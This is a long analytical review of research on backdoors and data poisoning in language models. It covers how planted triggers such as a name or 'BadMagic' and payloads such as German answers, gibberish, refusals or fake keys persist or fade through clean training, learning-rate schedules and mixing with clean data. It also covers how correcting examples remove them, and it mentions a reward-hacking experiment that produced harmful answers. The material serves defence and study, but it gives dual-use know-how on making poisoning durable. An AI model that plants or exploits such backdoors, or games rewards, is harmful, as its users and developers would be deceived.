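Wider gaps between poisoned documents should weaken a backdoor, because more of each document's effect fades before training ends. This seems to conflict with the finding that 250 documents work across very different amounts of clean data, but a logarithmic forgetting curve reduces the conflict. Making a run four times as long also quadruples the amount of training after each document, but with a slope of 0.21, each document loses only about 13 more percentage points of its original effect (0.21 × log₁₀ 4).

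The from-scratch runs allow a rougher but more complete check. The poisoned documents all differed, so the curve for paraphrases in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens is the closest match. It reaches zero after about 234 billion tokens. For documents scattered at random through a run of T tokens, where T is shorter than that, the average share left at the end is

0.21 × (log₁₀(234 billion / T) + 0.43)

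In the 13B run, which is longer, documents past the vanishing point count as zero. The last numerical column is this share multiplied by the number of documents.

| Run | Poisoned documents | Average share left | Documents' worth left | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, 6 billion tokens | 100 | 43% | 43 | Failed |
| 600M, 24 billion tokens | 250 | 30% | 75 | Worked |
| 2B, 20 billion tokens | 100 | 32% | 32 | Failed |
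| 2B, 80 billion tokens | 250 | 19% | 47 | Worked |
| 7B, 140 billion tokens | 250 | 14% | 35 | Worked |
| 13B, 260 billion tokens | 250 | 8% | 21 | Worked |

At a fixed model size, the curve ranks the runs correctly. It predicts that the 2B model ends with more of the poison left after 250 widely spaced documents than after 100 closely spaced ones. The faster curve for copies gives the same order, though the difference shrinks to 34 against 29. So backdoors need not last longer than facts to explain why the widely spaced poison succeeded.

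Forgetting alone wrongly predicts how the attack's success varies with model size. The 13B model ends with about half as much poison left as the 600M model, yet the attack failed in the 600M model. This again suggests that larger models learn more from each document, here at least twice as much, unless the backdoor faded more slowly in them. Xu and colleagues measured a size effect large enough to explain the difference, but on a very different task.

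The calculation assumes that poison in every model fades at the same rate as in one OLMo checkpoint, with the same batch size and learning rate throughout. It shows little more than that the two sets of results are compatible. In Pythia, the gaps between poisoned batches were at most five steps, so the curves predict only a small effect there, and Souly and colleagues saw hardly any.

### Varied and identical poisoned documents

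The 7B results at the large batch size also suggest that poisoning with varied documents would last longer than poisoning with copies of one document. No backdoor experiment seems to have tested this. Souly and colleagues varied their poisoned documents but did not run the same attack with copies.

Because the evidence on facts is mixed, varying the inserted text may affect what the model learns more than how long the model remembers it. A model trained on copies of one gibberish document could learn to recite that document rather than to write gibberish after new text.

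Xu and colleagues measured a similar difference with search queries. They gave each of 3.8 million pages 16 training examples, using either two queries eight times each or 16 different queries once each. On new queries, the model ranked the right page first 18.6% of the time after repeated training and 30.6% after varied training, compared with 12.0% before either kind of training. Repetition worked far better on the two repeated queries. By analogy, copied poison could look very strong on prompts close to the original document but have a low attack success rate on new prompts.

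### Facts that seem forgotten can leave traces

A model may still retain a fact after it stops giving the right answer. O'Neill and colleagues also wrote twenty facts into the model in sequence and tracked the log probability of each one. In 54 cases, the model eventually failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but it had typically kept 69% of the original gain in log probability.

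Models can also regain recall of old facts without seeing them again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that lost access to old facts when fine-tuning on new ones began, then recovered them as training on the same new facts continued. Recall then declined again, more slowly. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found a similar recovery in BERT, an older language model. Knowledge that seemed lost returned after the model trained on an unrelated type of fact.

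This makes a low attack success rate (ASR) hard to interpret. When clean fine-tuning brought the ASR of the Llama backdoor close to zero, the model may still have been much more likely to produce the payload after the trigger than a model never trained on the poison. Measuring the log probability of the payload alongside the ASR would show how much of the backdoor was left.

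## How the learning-rate schedule weights early and late data

If forgetting depends on the number and size of later updates, the learning-rate schedule should affect which parts of training a finished model retains best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) turns this idea into a formula. The formula can also be used to check why the language-switch backdoor faded in Pythia. Weight decay is far too weak to explain the fading, which leaves overwriting by other data as the remaining explanation.

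### What a re-evaluation curve measures

A training re-evaluation curve shows how well a finished model predicts each batch it trained on, plotted by when in training it saw the batch. Researchers load the final weights, run through the training batches in their original order, and record the loss on each. The batches are random samples from the same mixture of text, so early batches are no harder on average than late ones. If the model had retained everything equally, the curve would be flat. In practice it has a dip, where the loss is lower than on text the model has never seen. The loss on early batches is usually about the same as on unseen text.

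The dip in re-evaluation loss does not have to come at the end of training. In one schedule that Bergsma and colleagues tested, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. After the drop, the model's loss on new text kept falling but its re-evaluation loss rose, so the model was still improving overall while retaining less from each batch.

The team then tested whether the dip marks the best place for valuable data. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture with extra computer code. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. In all three schedules, the model that saw the code mixture where the curve was lowest predicted new code best. In the schedule with a sudden drop in learning rate, this lowest point came before the drop. Only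 the best position gave better results than spreading the code mixture evenly over the run.

None of these runs included poisoned data, and five billion tokens of varied code differ greatly from a few hundred documents that teach a single behavior, so the results are only a guide to where poison would last.

### The weights as a moving average

The formula applies to AdamW, a common version of Adam that handles weight decay separately from the gradient. In each step, AdamW shrinks every weight slightly and then moves it:

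new weight = (1 − η × λ) × old weight − η × d

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay setting and d is the direction that Adam computes from recent gradients. If a stands for η × λ, the same step can be written as

new weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × (−d / λ)

This is a moving average. Each step keeps most of the old value and mixes in a small amount of a new one. If a is 0.1 at every step, the latest update makes up 10% of the result, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%.

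When the learning rate changes during training, a changes with it. For a run of T steps, the share of update i in the final weights is

share(i) = a(i) × (1 − a(i+1)) × (1 − a(i+2)) × … × (1 − a(T))

A higher learning rate at one step therefore increases the share of that step's update and reduces the shares of all earlier updates.

Without weight decay, nothing shrinks the earlier updates, so the shares follow the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues found that a model trained without weight decay had nearly the same re-evaluation curve as one trained with very little.

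### Two schedules worked through

If a run has a constant learning rate and its values of a add up to 3, the first update's share is about 5% of the last update's. Each a is tiny, so the product of the (1 − a) factors after any update is very close to exp(−sum of the later a). For the first update, that sum is about 3, and exp(−3) is about 0.05.

Now suppose the learning rate starts at the same level but falls in a straight line to zero. Let u be the fraction of the run that remains. The rate is proportional to u, and the values of a still to come add up to 3u²/2, so

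share ∝ u × exp(−3u²/2)

The share is largest where 3u² = 1, or u ≈ 0.58, which is about 42% of the way through the run. It falls to zero at the end because the last updates are so small. The table gives each share as a percentage of the largest share in the same run.

| Point in the run | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 64% |
| 25% | 11% | 92% |
| 50% | 22% | 98% |
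| 75% | 47% | 65% |
| 90% | 74% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |
| End | 100% | 0% |

Linear decay halves the total of a, from 3 to 1.5. Doubling the starting rate restores the total to 3 and moves the peak to 59% of the way through training. The measured curves shift in the same direction. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately, the dip came later whenever the total of a rose. Changes that raised the total by the same amount gave curves of nearly the same shape.

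### Why early updates count for less than their share

The calculated shares alone overstate the influence of early data. When the learning rate rose and fell several times, the formula gave several peaks, but the early peaks in the measured curve were much weaker than calculated.

Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to drift. A training step computes an update that suits the network at that moment. Later steps change the rest of the network, so the update may no longer help with the batch it came from. An update that once linked a trigger to German could lose its effect in this way, even if weight decay had hardly shrunk it.

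They correct for drift with a second factor, the fraction of the run completed when the model saw the batch:

predicted dip ∝ √share × (fraction completed)^m

The larger the exponent m, the later in training a batch must come to leave a visible trace. m depends on the amount of data per parameter and on the total of a. For example, setting m to 2 moves the deepest point for the linear schedule above from 42% to about 82% of the way through training. With a constant learning rate, the deepest point stays at the end.

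The team used models with 111 million parameters to estimate how m varies, then predicted the curves of models with up to 3.3 billion. The correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 97% to 99% at every size. With a single fixed m, it fell to 84% for the 610-million-parameter models. The team had estimated m from runs with linear decay. The correlation was 94% on runs with a cosine schedule like Pythia's, and estimating m from cosine runs raised it to 98%.

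A correlation shows only that the dip has the right shape and position. The formula doesn't predict the dip's depth, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of a backdoor would survive. The measured dips were shallower in models trained on more data per parameter.

A low re-evaluation loss also does not guarantee that a model can apply what it learned to new text. When the team compared schedules, positions with the same re-evaluation loss led to different results on new code. The team suggests that some schedules encourage the model to memorize batches and others to learn general patterns. A backdoor has to work on prompts the model has never seen, so its persistence could differ between schedules for the same reason.

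### Weight decay is too weak to explain the fading in Pythia

The learning rate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model peaks at 0.00012 and falls to 0.000012 by the end of training. Common weight decay settings are 0.01 and 0.1, and Bergsma and colleagues used 0.1 in their placement tests. The table shows how much weight decay alone would shrink an earlier update at each setting, assuming the optimizer applies it as AdamW does. The halfway rows also assume the clean training followed Pythia's original schedule. The last row applies the same calculation to the Llama backdoor that nearly disappeared during fine-tuning.

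| Clean training | Steps | Sum of learning rates | Shrinkage at 0.1 | Shrinkage at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, end of pretraining | 995 | 0.012 | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Pythia, from halfway | 1,700 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, from halfway | 3,000 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Pythia, the whole second half | 72,000 | 2.3 | 20% | 2.3% |
| Llama, after early poison | 3,100 | 0.16 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

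The attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily over the last 995 steps of pretraining, but weight decay shrank the poisoned updates by at most about 0.1%. If the poison had raised the log-odds of a switch to German from 0 to 5, and that gain shrank in proportion, the log-odds would fall to 4.994 and the probability would stay at 99.3%.

Overwriting by the clean updates must therefore have caused nearly all of the fading. The model took five poisoned steps and 995 clean ones at the same learning rate, so the clean steps together could move a weight up to 199 times as far as the poisoned steps could. Most of that movement probably canceled out, but a small consistent part could have been enough to weaken the backdoor.

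The same is true of the Llama backdoor, since weight decay could account for only a percent or two. Weight decay may matter more over a longer stretch of training. At a setting of 0.1, an update made halfway through Pythia's pretraining would shrink by about a fifth by the end of the run. This fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay speeds up forgetting.

The learning rates in the Llama test add up to a total between the totals for the two halfway tests in Pythia. This is further evidence that the learning rate is not the main reason the backdoor faded faster in Llama.

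The formula also gives a rough estimate for Pythia's whole run. With a weight decay of 0.1, the shares peak about 30% of the way through, and an update near step 142,000 has only a fifth of the largest share. Correcting for drift can reverse that order. If m is again set to 2 for illustration, the predicted dip is deeper for later batches, up to the last step. A batch from step 35,000 would leave a dip about 14% as deep as one from the end, and a batch from the halfway point would leave one about 52% as deep.

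In this calculation, late data gets a high weight because Pythia's learning rate falls only to a tenth of its peak, not to zero. Hubble used the same kind of schedule, and its models retained texts from the last quarter of training best.

### Higher learning rates in the clean phase

If clean training removes backdoors by overwriting them, larger updates should remove them faster. Two studies that varied the learning rate of clean training support this, although neither used language models.

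In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) studied image classifiers trained by federated learning, in which many devices (clients) train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. In the main experiments, 10 of 100 clients planted a backdoor over 200 rounds, and training then continued for 4,000 rounds without the attack. They measured the backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the backdoor's success rate was above 50%.

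In experiments, raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened the longest lifespan an attacker could achieve for a poisoned behavior. The reduction was up to 79.8% for a simple attack that relabels images and 87% to 100% for four more sophisticated attacks.

These figures overstate the effect of the clean phase, because the honest clients also used the higher rate during the attack, which left some of the backdoors weaker from the start. For Chameleon, one of the sophisticated attacks, the highest average success rate during the attack fell by 52 percentage points. The best evidence comes from A3FL, another sophisticated attack, whose highest average success rate fell by only 4 points but whose lifespan still fell by 87%. The higher rate seems to have barely weakened this backdoor while it was forming and then erased it much sooner.

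A low clean learning rate can also make an attack look more durable than it is. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply to 0.002 when the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame replaced that schedule with a constant rate of 0.02, the attack's lifespan fell by up to 79% and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

Raising the honest clients' weight decay tenfold shortened the four lifespans by 62% to 100%, but in most cases made little difference to ordinary accuracy. Weight decay can therefore matter, though these models were trained at far higher learning rates than Pythia and with a different optimizer.

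In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested more carefully whether a high learning rate removes a backdoor or just damages the model. They put backdoors into world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, and used these models to train a separate controller to make a simulated figure walk. When the trigger appears in the camera image, the backdoor makes the controller take an action the attacker chose.

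The researchers fine-tuned two world models, one poisoned and one never poisoned, on clean data at three learning rates and trained a new controller each time. The table shows the controllers' scores for the runs that used all of the clean data.

| Fine-tuning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Unpoisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
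| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

At the lowest learning rate, the poisoned model worked normally without the trigger and failed completely with it. Only the highest rate removed this difference, but it also cut the poisoned model's normal score by about a third and left the unpoisoned model almost useless.

With less clean data, the highest rate brought all four scores below 60, so the effect of the trigger disappeared only because performance was poor overall. Oddly, the poisoned model did much better than the unpoisoned one at this rate with the full data. Results at such a high rate may vary a lot from run to run.

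This backdoor was probably harder to remove than one from poisoned documents, because the attacker controlled the whole training process and designed the model to survive later use. Still, developers of language models face a similar practical problem. They need a learning rate high enough to overwrite the backdoor but low enough to preserve everything else, and such a rate may not exist.

A never-poisoned control also matters for measuring how much a repair lowers accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that the original training never lowered the learning rate for three of the sixteen attacks in a public benchmark of image backdoors. Fine-tuning such a model tends to raise its accuracy, which makes removing the backdoor look harmless or even beneficial. For one of the three attacks, they put unpoisoned models through the same repairs, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points.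 When they lowered the rate properly during the original training, the repairs reduced accuracy by 0.8 points instead.

### Final phases with a low learning rate

In mid-training, developers often lower the learning rate toward zero while giving extra weight to selected data, such as mathematics or code. Clean data in this phase probably does little to remove an older backdoor because the learning rate is so low. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the whole run, the last 10% of steps account for 1% of the sum of the learning rates. In Pythia's schedule, they account for about 2%. Higher-quality data doesn't change these shares, although some of it may happen to train against the payload.

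The model has little time to forget poison that appears in the final phase, but the updates that teach the backdoor are also small. Which effect is stronger depends on how low the learning rate goes. Pythia learned the switch to German from four or five fully poisoned batches at a tenth of its peak rate, so that rate offers little protection against a large dose. In the Llama fine-tuning runs, poison at the end of a linear decay had almost no effect.

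An experiment by Meta suggests the same for useful data. Meta trained two of its Llama 3 models in a final phase on the training set of GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. The model with 8 billion parameters improved a lot on the GSM8K test, but the one with 405 billion did not. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0000008 to zero. The model could hardly have learned anything from the data. A model that large may also have had little left to learn from word problems.

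They tested the effect directly on a model with 3.9 billion parameters. After it had trained on 900 billion tokens and its learning rate had reached zero, they raised the rate again and trained it on another 18 billion tokens. These included 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics, placed either halfway through or at the end. At all three peak rates they tried, the model predicted new mathematical text better when the extra mathematics came halfway through. At the highest rate, however, even the model trained in this order did worse than it had before the extra training.

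By analogy, poisoned documents would have the most effect near the start of a final phase, while the learning rate is still fairly high, and the least in the last few steps. Direct tests of poison in these phases seem scarce. The closest evidence comes from Banaei and colleagues, who inserted ordinary documents into OLMo 2's mid-training and found that early and late ones left about the same trace.

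A selected dataset could also raise the risk, because it is smaller than the open web and a few hundred poisoned documents would make up a larger share of it. Developers sometimes train on such data more than once, which could raise the risk further. But stricter filtering may keep the poisoned documents out.

Bergsma and colleagues suggest that developers could place undesirable data away from the dip, so that the model retains less of it. Developers can't do this directly with poisoned documents, because they don't know which documents are poisoned. But they could train early in the run on the sources that outsiders can most easily edit, and keep those sources out of the part where the formula predicts the deepest dip.

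## When clean data without the trigger strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened a backdoor or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that it can also strengthen one. Fine-tuning models on their poisoned examples alone had almost no visible effect, but when they mixed in clean examples of the same kind, the models learned a strong backdoor.

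### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contain no German words. The original model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

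The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and gave them everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story. The trigger was the name Michael, and the payload was an answer in German. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt named Michael, and never when the prompt had another name or none. In a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the rate from zero to 98.7%.

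The model needs the name to tell the two kinds of list apart. When the team removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

Adding clean lists also lengthened the training, because the team always went through the data ten times. To check whether the extra steps caused the effect, they trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. It still never answered in German. The team didn't run this control for the smaller mixtures. Even with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time, and about as often for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

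### How much poison the effect needs

With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the peak came at 35% and the average at 30% was 36.7%, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain. Still, a developer who tested a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the same data with clean examples.

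Clean data cannot make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave an average rate of 18% and 1,500 gave 70%. When poison is scarce, too much clean data also weakens the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, the two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while the two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%.

Clarke and colleagues link this to the number of poisoned examples in each batch. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, they saw no German answers at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, even though smaller batches mean more training steps. German answers began to appear at sizes of 128 and 256, when a batch held roughly one poisoned list on average. One per batch isn't a strict minimum, because 1,500 poisoned lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, with about one poisoned list for every two batches.

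Enough poisoned data can also create the backdoor without clean data. Gemma began to learn the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to poison a model, so the team looked for the effect in other settings. In one experiment, each poisoned example is a request for a bird species for a user named Michael, answered with an obsolete name from *Birds of America*, a book from 1838. Training on such answers can make a model respond to unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. In the clean examples, other users get names from the same book that are still in use.

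With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the answers to Michael had the old-fashioned persona. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma, while the rate for other names stayed near its starting level. These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked a sample of the answers it had counted and found a consistent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. But the gap between Michael and the other names is much too large for lenient judging to explain.

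Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the stated measure of success without doing the task well. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. The team tested whether the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as telling a user that a child who may have swallowed a button battery needs no help. With the inoculation prompt, 6.7% of answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned after training on poisoned examples alone, compared with 15.7% after training on a mix that was 80% clean. Both cases used the same total number of examples and training steps.

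The team also poisoned a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the team added 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, that share was 60.5%. Every run took the same number of steps, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the added data and only about 8 times with it.

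The clean digits also made the backdoor more precise. Without them, the network labeled nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but it also labeled 83.5% of unpatched ones as 7. The clean digits removed this error, and the network still labeled patched digits as 7.

### Clean data that resembles the poison

The effect is strongest when the clean examples share the poison's task and format but lack its trigger and payload. The table compares such data with less similar clean data. The rates are for prompts or images with the trigger. The language model is Qwen3-8B. The number-list row comes from a separate set of runs with 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 other examples.

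| Experiment | Similar clean data | Payload rate | Less similar clean data | Payload rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Lists for other users | 33.6% | General instructions | 0% |
| Bird names | Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% | General instructions | 0.5% or less |
| Reward hacking | Normal answers to similar tasks | 15.7% | Math word problems | 6.0% |
| Digits | Unpatched 0s to 4s | 60.5% | Unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s | 6.2% |

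The line between similar and unrelated data is not sharp. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised the rate to 9.7%, possibly because many of the poisoned tasks were also short everyday requests. Adding unrelated data also doesn't cancel the effect of similar data. When general instructions replaced half of the clean number lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

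All of the added digits train the model against the payload, because their labels are correct and none is a 7. Yet the 0s to 4s strengthened the backdoor on other digits, while the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s slightly weakened it. An example that opposes the payload can therefore help the attacker if it mainly teaches the model that the payload depends on the trigger.

### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data and adds a penalty for large weights. In their model, an example has two features, the task and the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so it cannot show which of them goes with the payload. The penalty then favors the task, because a network represents a whole request for number lists much more strongly than a single name, so a small weight on the task is enough to fit the data.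 In an ordinary conversation, the task is absent and the payload doesn't appear.

Clean examples contain the task without the payload, which pushes the weight on the task toward zero. The trigger then has to account for the payload, and it can also occur in ordinary conversation. The share of the payload that the model assigns to the trigger is

share = 1 / (1 + T/P + T/(K + q × C))

where P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The resemblance q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. T and K express the penalties on the trigger and the task as numbers of examples.

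The team illustrate the formula with T = 1,500 and K = 50. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the share is 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples with a resemblance of 1 raises it to 76%, and adding more of them could not raise it above 77%. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, the share cannot exceed about 6%, which matches the finding that clean data cannot make up for too little poison.

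#### A simplified example

The following illustration gives the task and the trigger equal strength, unlike the paper's model. Let a be the weight on the task and b the weight on the trigger. The target is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and the penalty is 10. With P poisoned examples, C clean examples of the same task without the trigger, and R correcting examples of that task with it, the best weights satisfy

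(P + C + R + 10) × a + (P + R) × b = P

(P + R) × a + (P + R + 10) × b = P

| Training data | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned examples | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus 1,000 clean examples | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 100 correcting examples | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In an ordinary conversation that mentions the trigger, only b counts, so the clean examples nearly double the strength of the backdoor. On the poisoned task, the response to the trigger is a + b, which hardly changes. Similarly, the digit classifier's response to patched digits from 0 to 4 stayed about the same, while its response to other patched digits rose sharply.

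The correcting examples weaken the backdoor because half of the examples with the trigger now show normal behavior. The effect can be stronger in real models. In one case, about 200 correcting examples largely removed a backdoor from Llama.

#### Evidence for and against the account

Measurements inside the network fit the explanation. The team measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity from that of the original Qwen3-8B in the direction associated with German. Telling the original model to answer in German changed its activity by 736 units. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the activity moved 100 units toward German on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, though the model still answered in English. After training on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it moved 600 units on prompts with Michael and hardly at all on the others.

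The formula can't account for Gemma learning the backdoor from poison alone. It also predicts that the best mixture is half poison when the clean data fully resembles the poison, but the measured peak was at 30% to 35% poison. A lower resemblance, q, would move the predicted peak, but matching the measured one would require a q of only about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the lists look almost identical.

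The optimizer also matters. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, although it may simply have trained too little in those runs.

### Mixed data and later clean data

Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples together in every training set they tested. They did not test further training on clean data after the poisoning, so their result concerns how a model learns a backdoor and gives little evidence about how long it keeps one.

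The simplified example suggests that the order of poisoned and clean data matters a lot. Suppose a model trains on the 100 poisoned examples first and ends with a and b both at 0.48. It then trains only on clean examples without the trigger. These push a toward zero but don't change b, because the trigger is absent. The backdoor in ordinary conversation stays at 0.48 instead of rising to 0.90, because that rise requires poisoned examples still in the data to shift the payload onto the trigger. In a real network, the backdoor could also fade through overwriting, as the language switch in Pythia did.

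Clean training after poisoning can also strengthen a backdoor through reward, rather than through a contrast between examples with and without the trigger. In Zhang (2026), *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuning taught a model to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled, but the attack almost never worked at first. The tool returned correct answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using it, and the attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

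Clarke and colleagues did most of their language-model runs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In a side experiment, they trained all of Gemma's weights on equal numbers of poisoned and clean lists. All nine runs learned the backdoor, but six later lost it completely and did not regain it, even though the poison was still in the data. None of the nine LoRA runs on the same data lost it. The two groups used different learning rates, so the cause is unclear, but persistence measured with LoRA may not carry over to full training.

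The team did not test pretraining. The effect probably adds little to the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining, because the corpus is already full of ordinary text like the openings of the poisoned documents. In the formula, q × C is so large that more clean data can hardly raise the share. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also had trigger-free refusals that already supplied the contrast, so their finding that extra ordinary instructions made little difference does not conflict with the new result.

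Pretraining could be more vulnerable if the poison used a format that was rare in the rest of the corpus, such as an unusual kind of log file. Adding clean documents in that format could then help the model connect the payload with the trigger. But poisoned documents in a realistic attack are usually hundreds of batches apart, much farther than in any of the mixtures that worked in fine-tuning.

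## Weakening a backdoor with a small number of clean examples

A hundred well-chosen clean examples can weaken a backdoor more than billions of tokens of ordinary text. The examples have to oppose the backdoor directly, either by showing normal behavior after the trigger (correcting examples) or by training against the payload without the trigger (payload-opposing examples). Souly and colleagues tested payload-opposing examples on their language-switch backdoor, and later studies tested correcting examples on other backdoors. The examples nearly removed some backdoors but hardly changed others.

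### German questions with English answers

Souly and colleagues wanted to imitate alignment training, in which developers teach a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests. They used German to represent harmful behavior, so they prepared 2,000 German questions with English answers, using question-and-answer pairs that were not in their earlier experiments.

They started with two GPT-3.5-turbo models that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 90 of them poisoned for one model and 180 for the other. They then trained both on 1,000 of the German questions, one per step, with OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier set to 2. The first 50 to 100 questions sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR). One hundred brought it below 30%, but not to zero.

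The second test used the Pythia model that had learned the language switch in pretraining. Some copies of the model had first gone through instruction tuning with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, for 813 steps of 64 examples each. The team trained the model on all 2,000 German questions in 250 steps of eight questions each, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The attack success rate fell almost to zero with or without the instruction tuning.

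Souly and colleagues do not describe a matching run with ordinary English questions, so any 100 examples might have had the same effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, but their poisoning runs make this unlikely. With the same training settings, 90 or fewer poisoned examples gave an ASR above 80% even in a dataset of 100,000. The backdoor therefore persisted even with an average of at least 1,100 ordinary examples between one poisoned example and the next.

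The GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to undo. The team point out that it came from fine-tuning, and that OpenAI's service very likely trains only a small number of weights. The repair also has a drawback, because most users who ask a question in German want a German answer. This is less of a problem for a developer who trains against a payload that nobody wants, such as help with a crime.

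### Whether the examples contained the trigger

The Ars Technica article *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* described this experiment differently. According to the article, the 50 to 100 examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, which would make them correcting examples.

The article is wrong about the clean examples. Souly and colleagues describe them, in both their text and the caption to their results, as German questions answered in English, and mention no trigger in the questions. The examples opposed the backdoor's payload. The article also says that the researchers installed this backdoor with 250 bad examples, but the 250-document result concerns a gibberish backdoor in other models. Finally, it presents 100 and 2,000 examples as different amounts of the same treatment, although the figure of 100 comes from GPT-3.5-turbo and the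 figure of 2,000 from Pythia.

The distinction matters in practice because only correcting examples depend on knowing the trigger.

### The same 100 examples with and without the trigger

Training on the trigger itself is an older idea. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defense for image classifiers, looks for a small patch that makes the network assign any image to one particular class. It then fine-tunes the network on images that carry the patch but keep their correct labels.

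Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran the clearest test of using correcting examples to weaken backdoors in language models. They put backdoors into the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The trigger was the word "BadMagic" or a line stating the current year. The payload was an insult, a stock refusal, or a fake secret key inserted into code.

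They then fine-tuned each model on 100 clean Alpaca examples for five epochs, or about 60 steps. One version left the prompts unchanged, and the other inserted the trigger into every prompt but kept the normal answer. The table gives the range of ASRs across the two models and two triggers.

| Payload | Before | After 100 examples without the trigger | After the same 100 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
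| Insult | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% |
| Refusal | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Secret key in code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% |

The benefit of including the trigger in the clean examples is clearest for the refusal backdoor. Training on the same questions and answers removed it almost completely when the trigger was included, but had almost no effect otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed the insult backdoor, which had been trained on 1,000 examples. The refusal backdoor had been trained on 3,000 examples, each shown twice.

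The secret-key backdoor survived even the correcting examples, probably because these were general Alpaca prompts with the trigger added, and few of them asked for code. The backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The poisoned training data had already included triggered requests for other things, with normal answers, so the correcting examples mostly trained the model to do what it already did.

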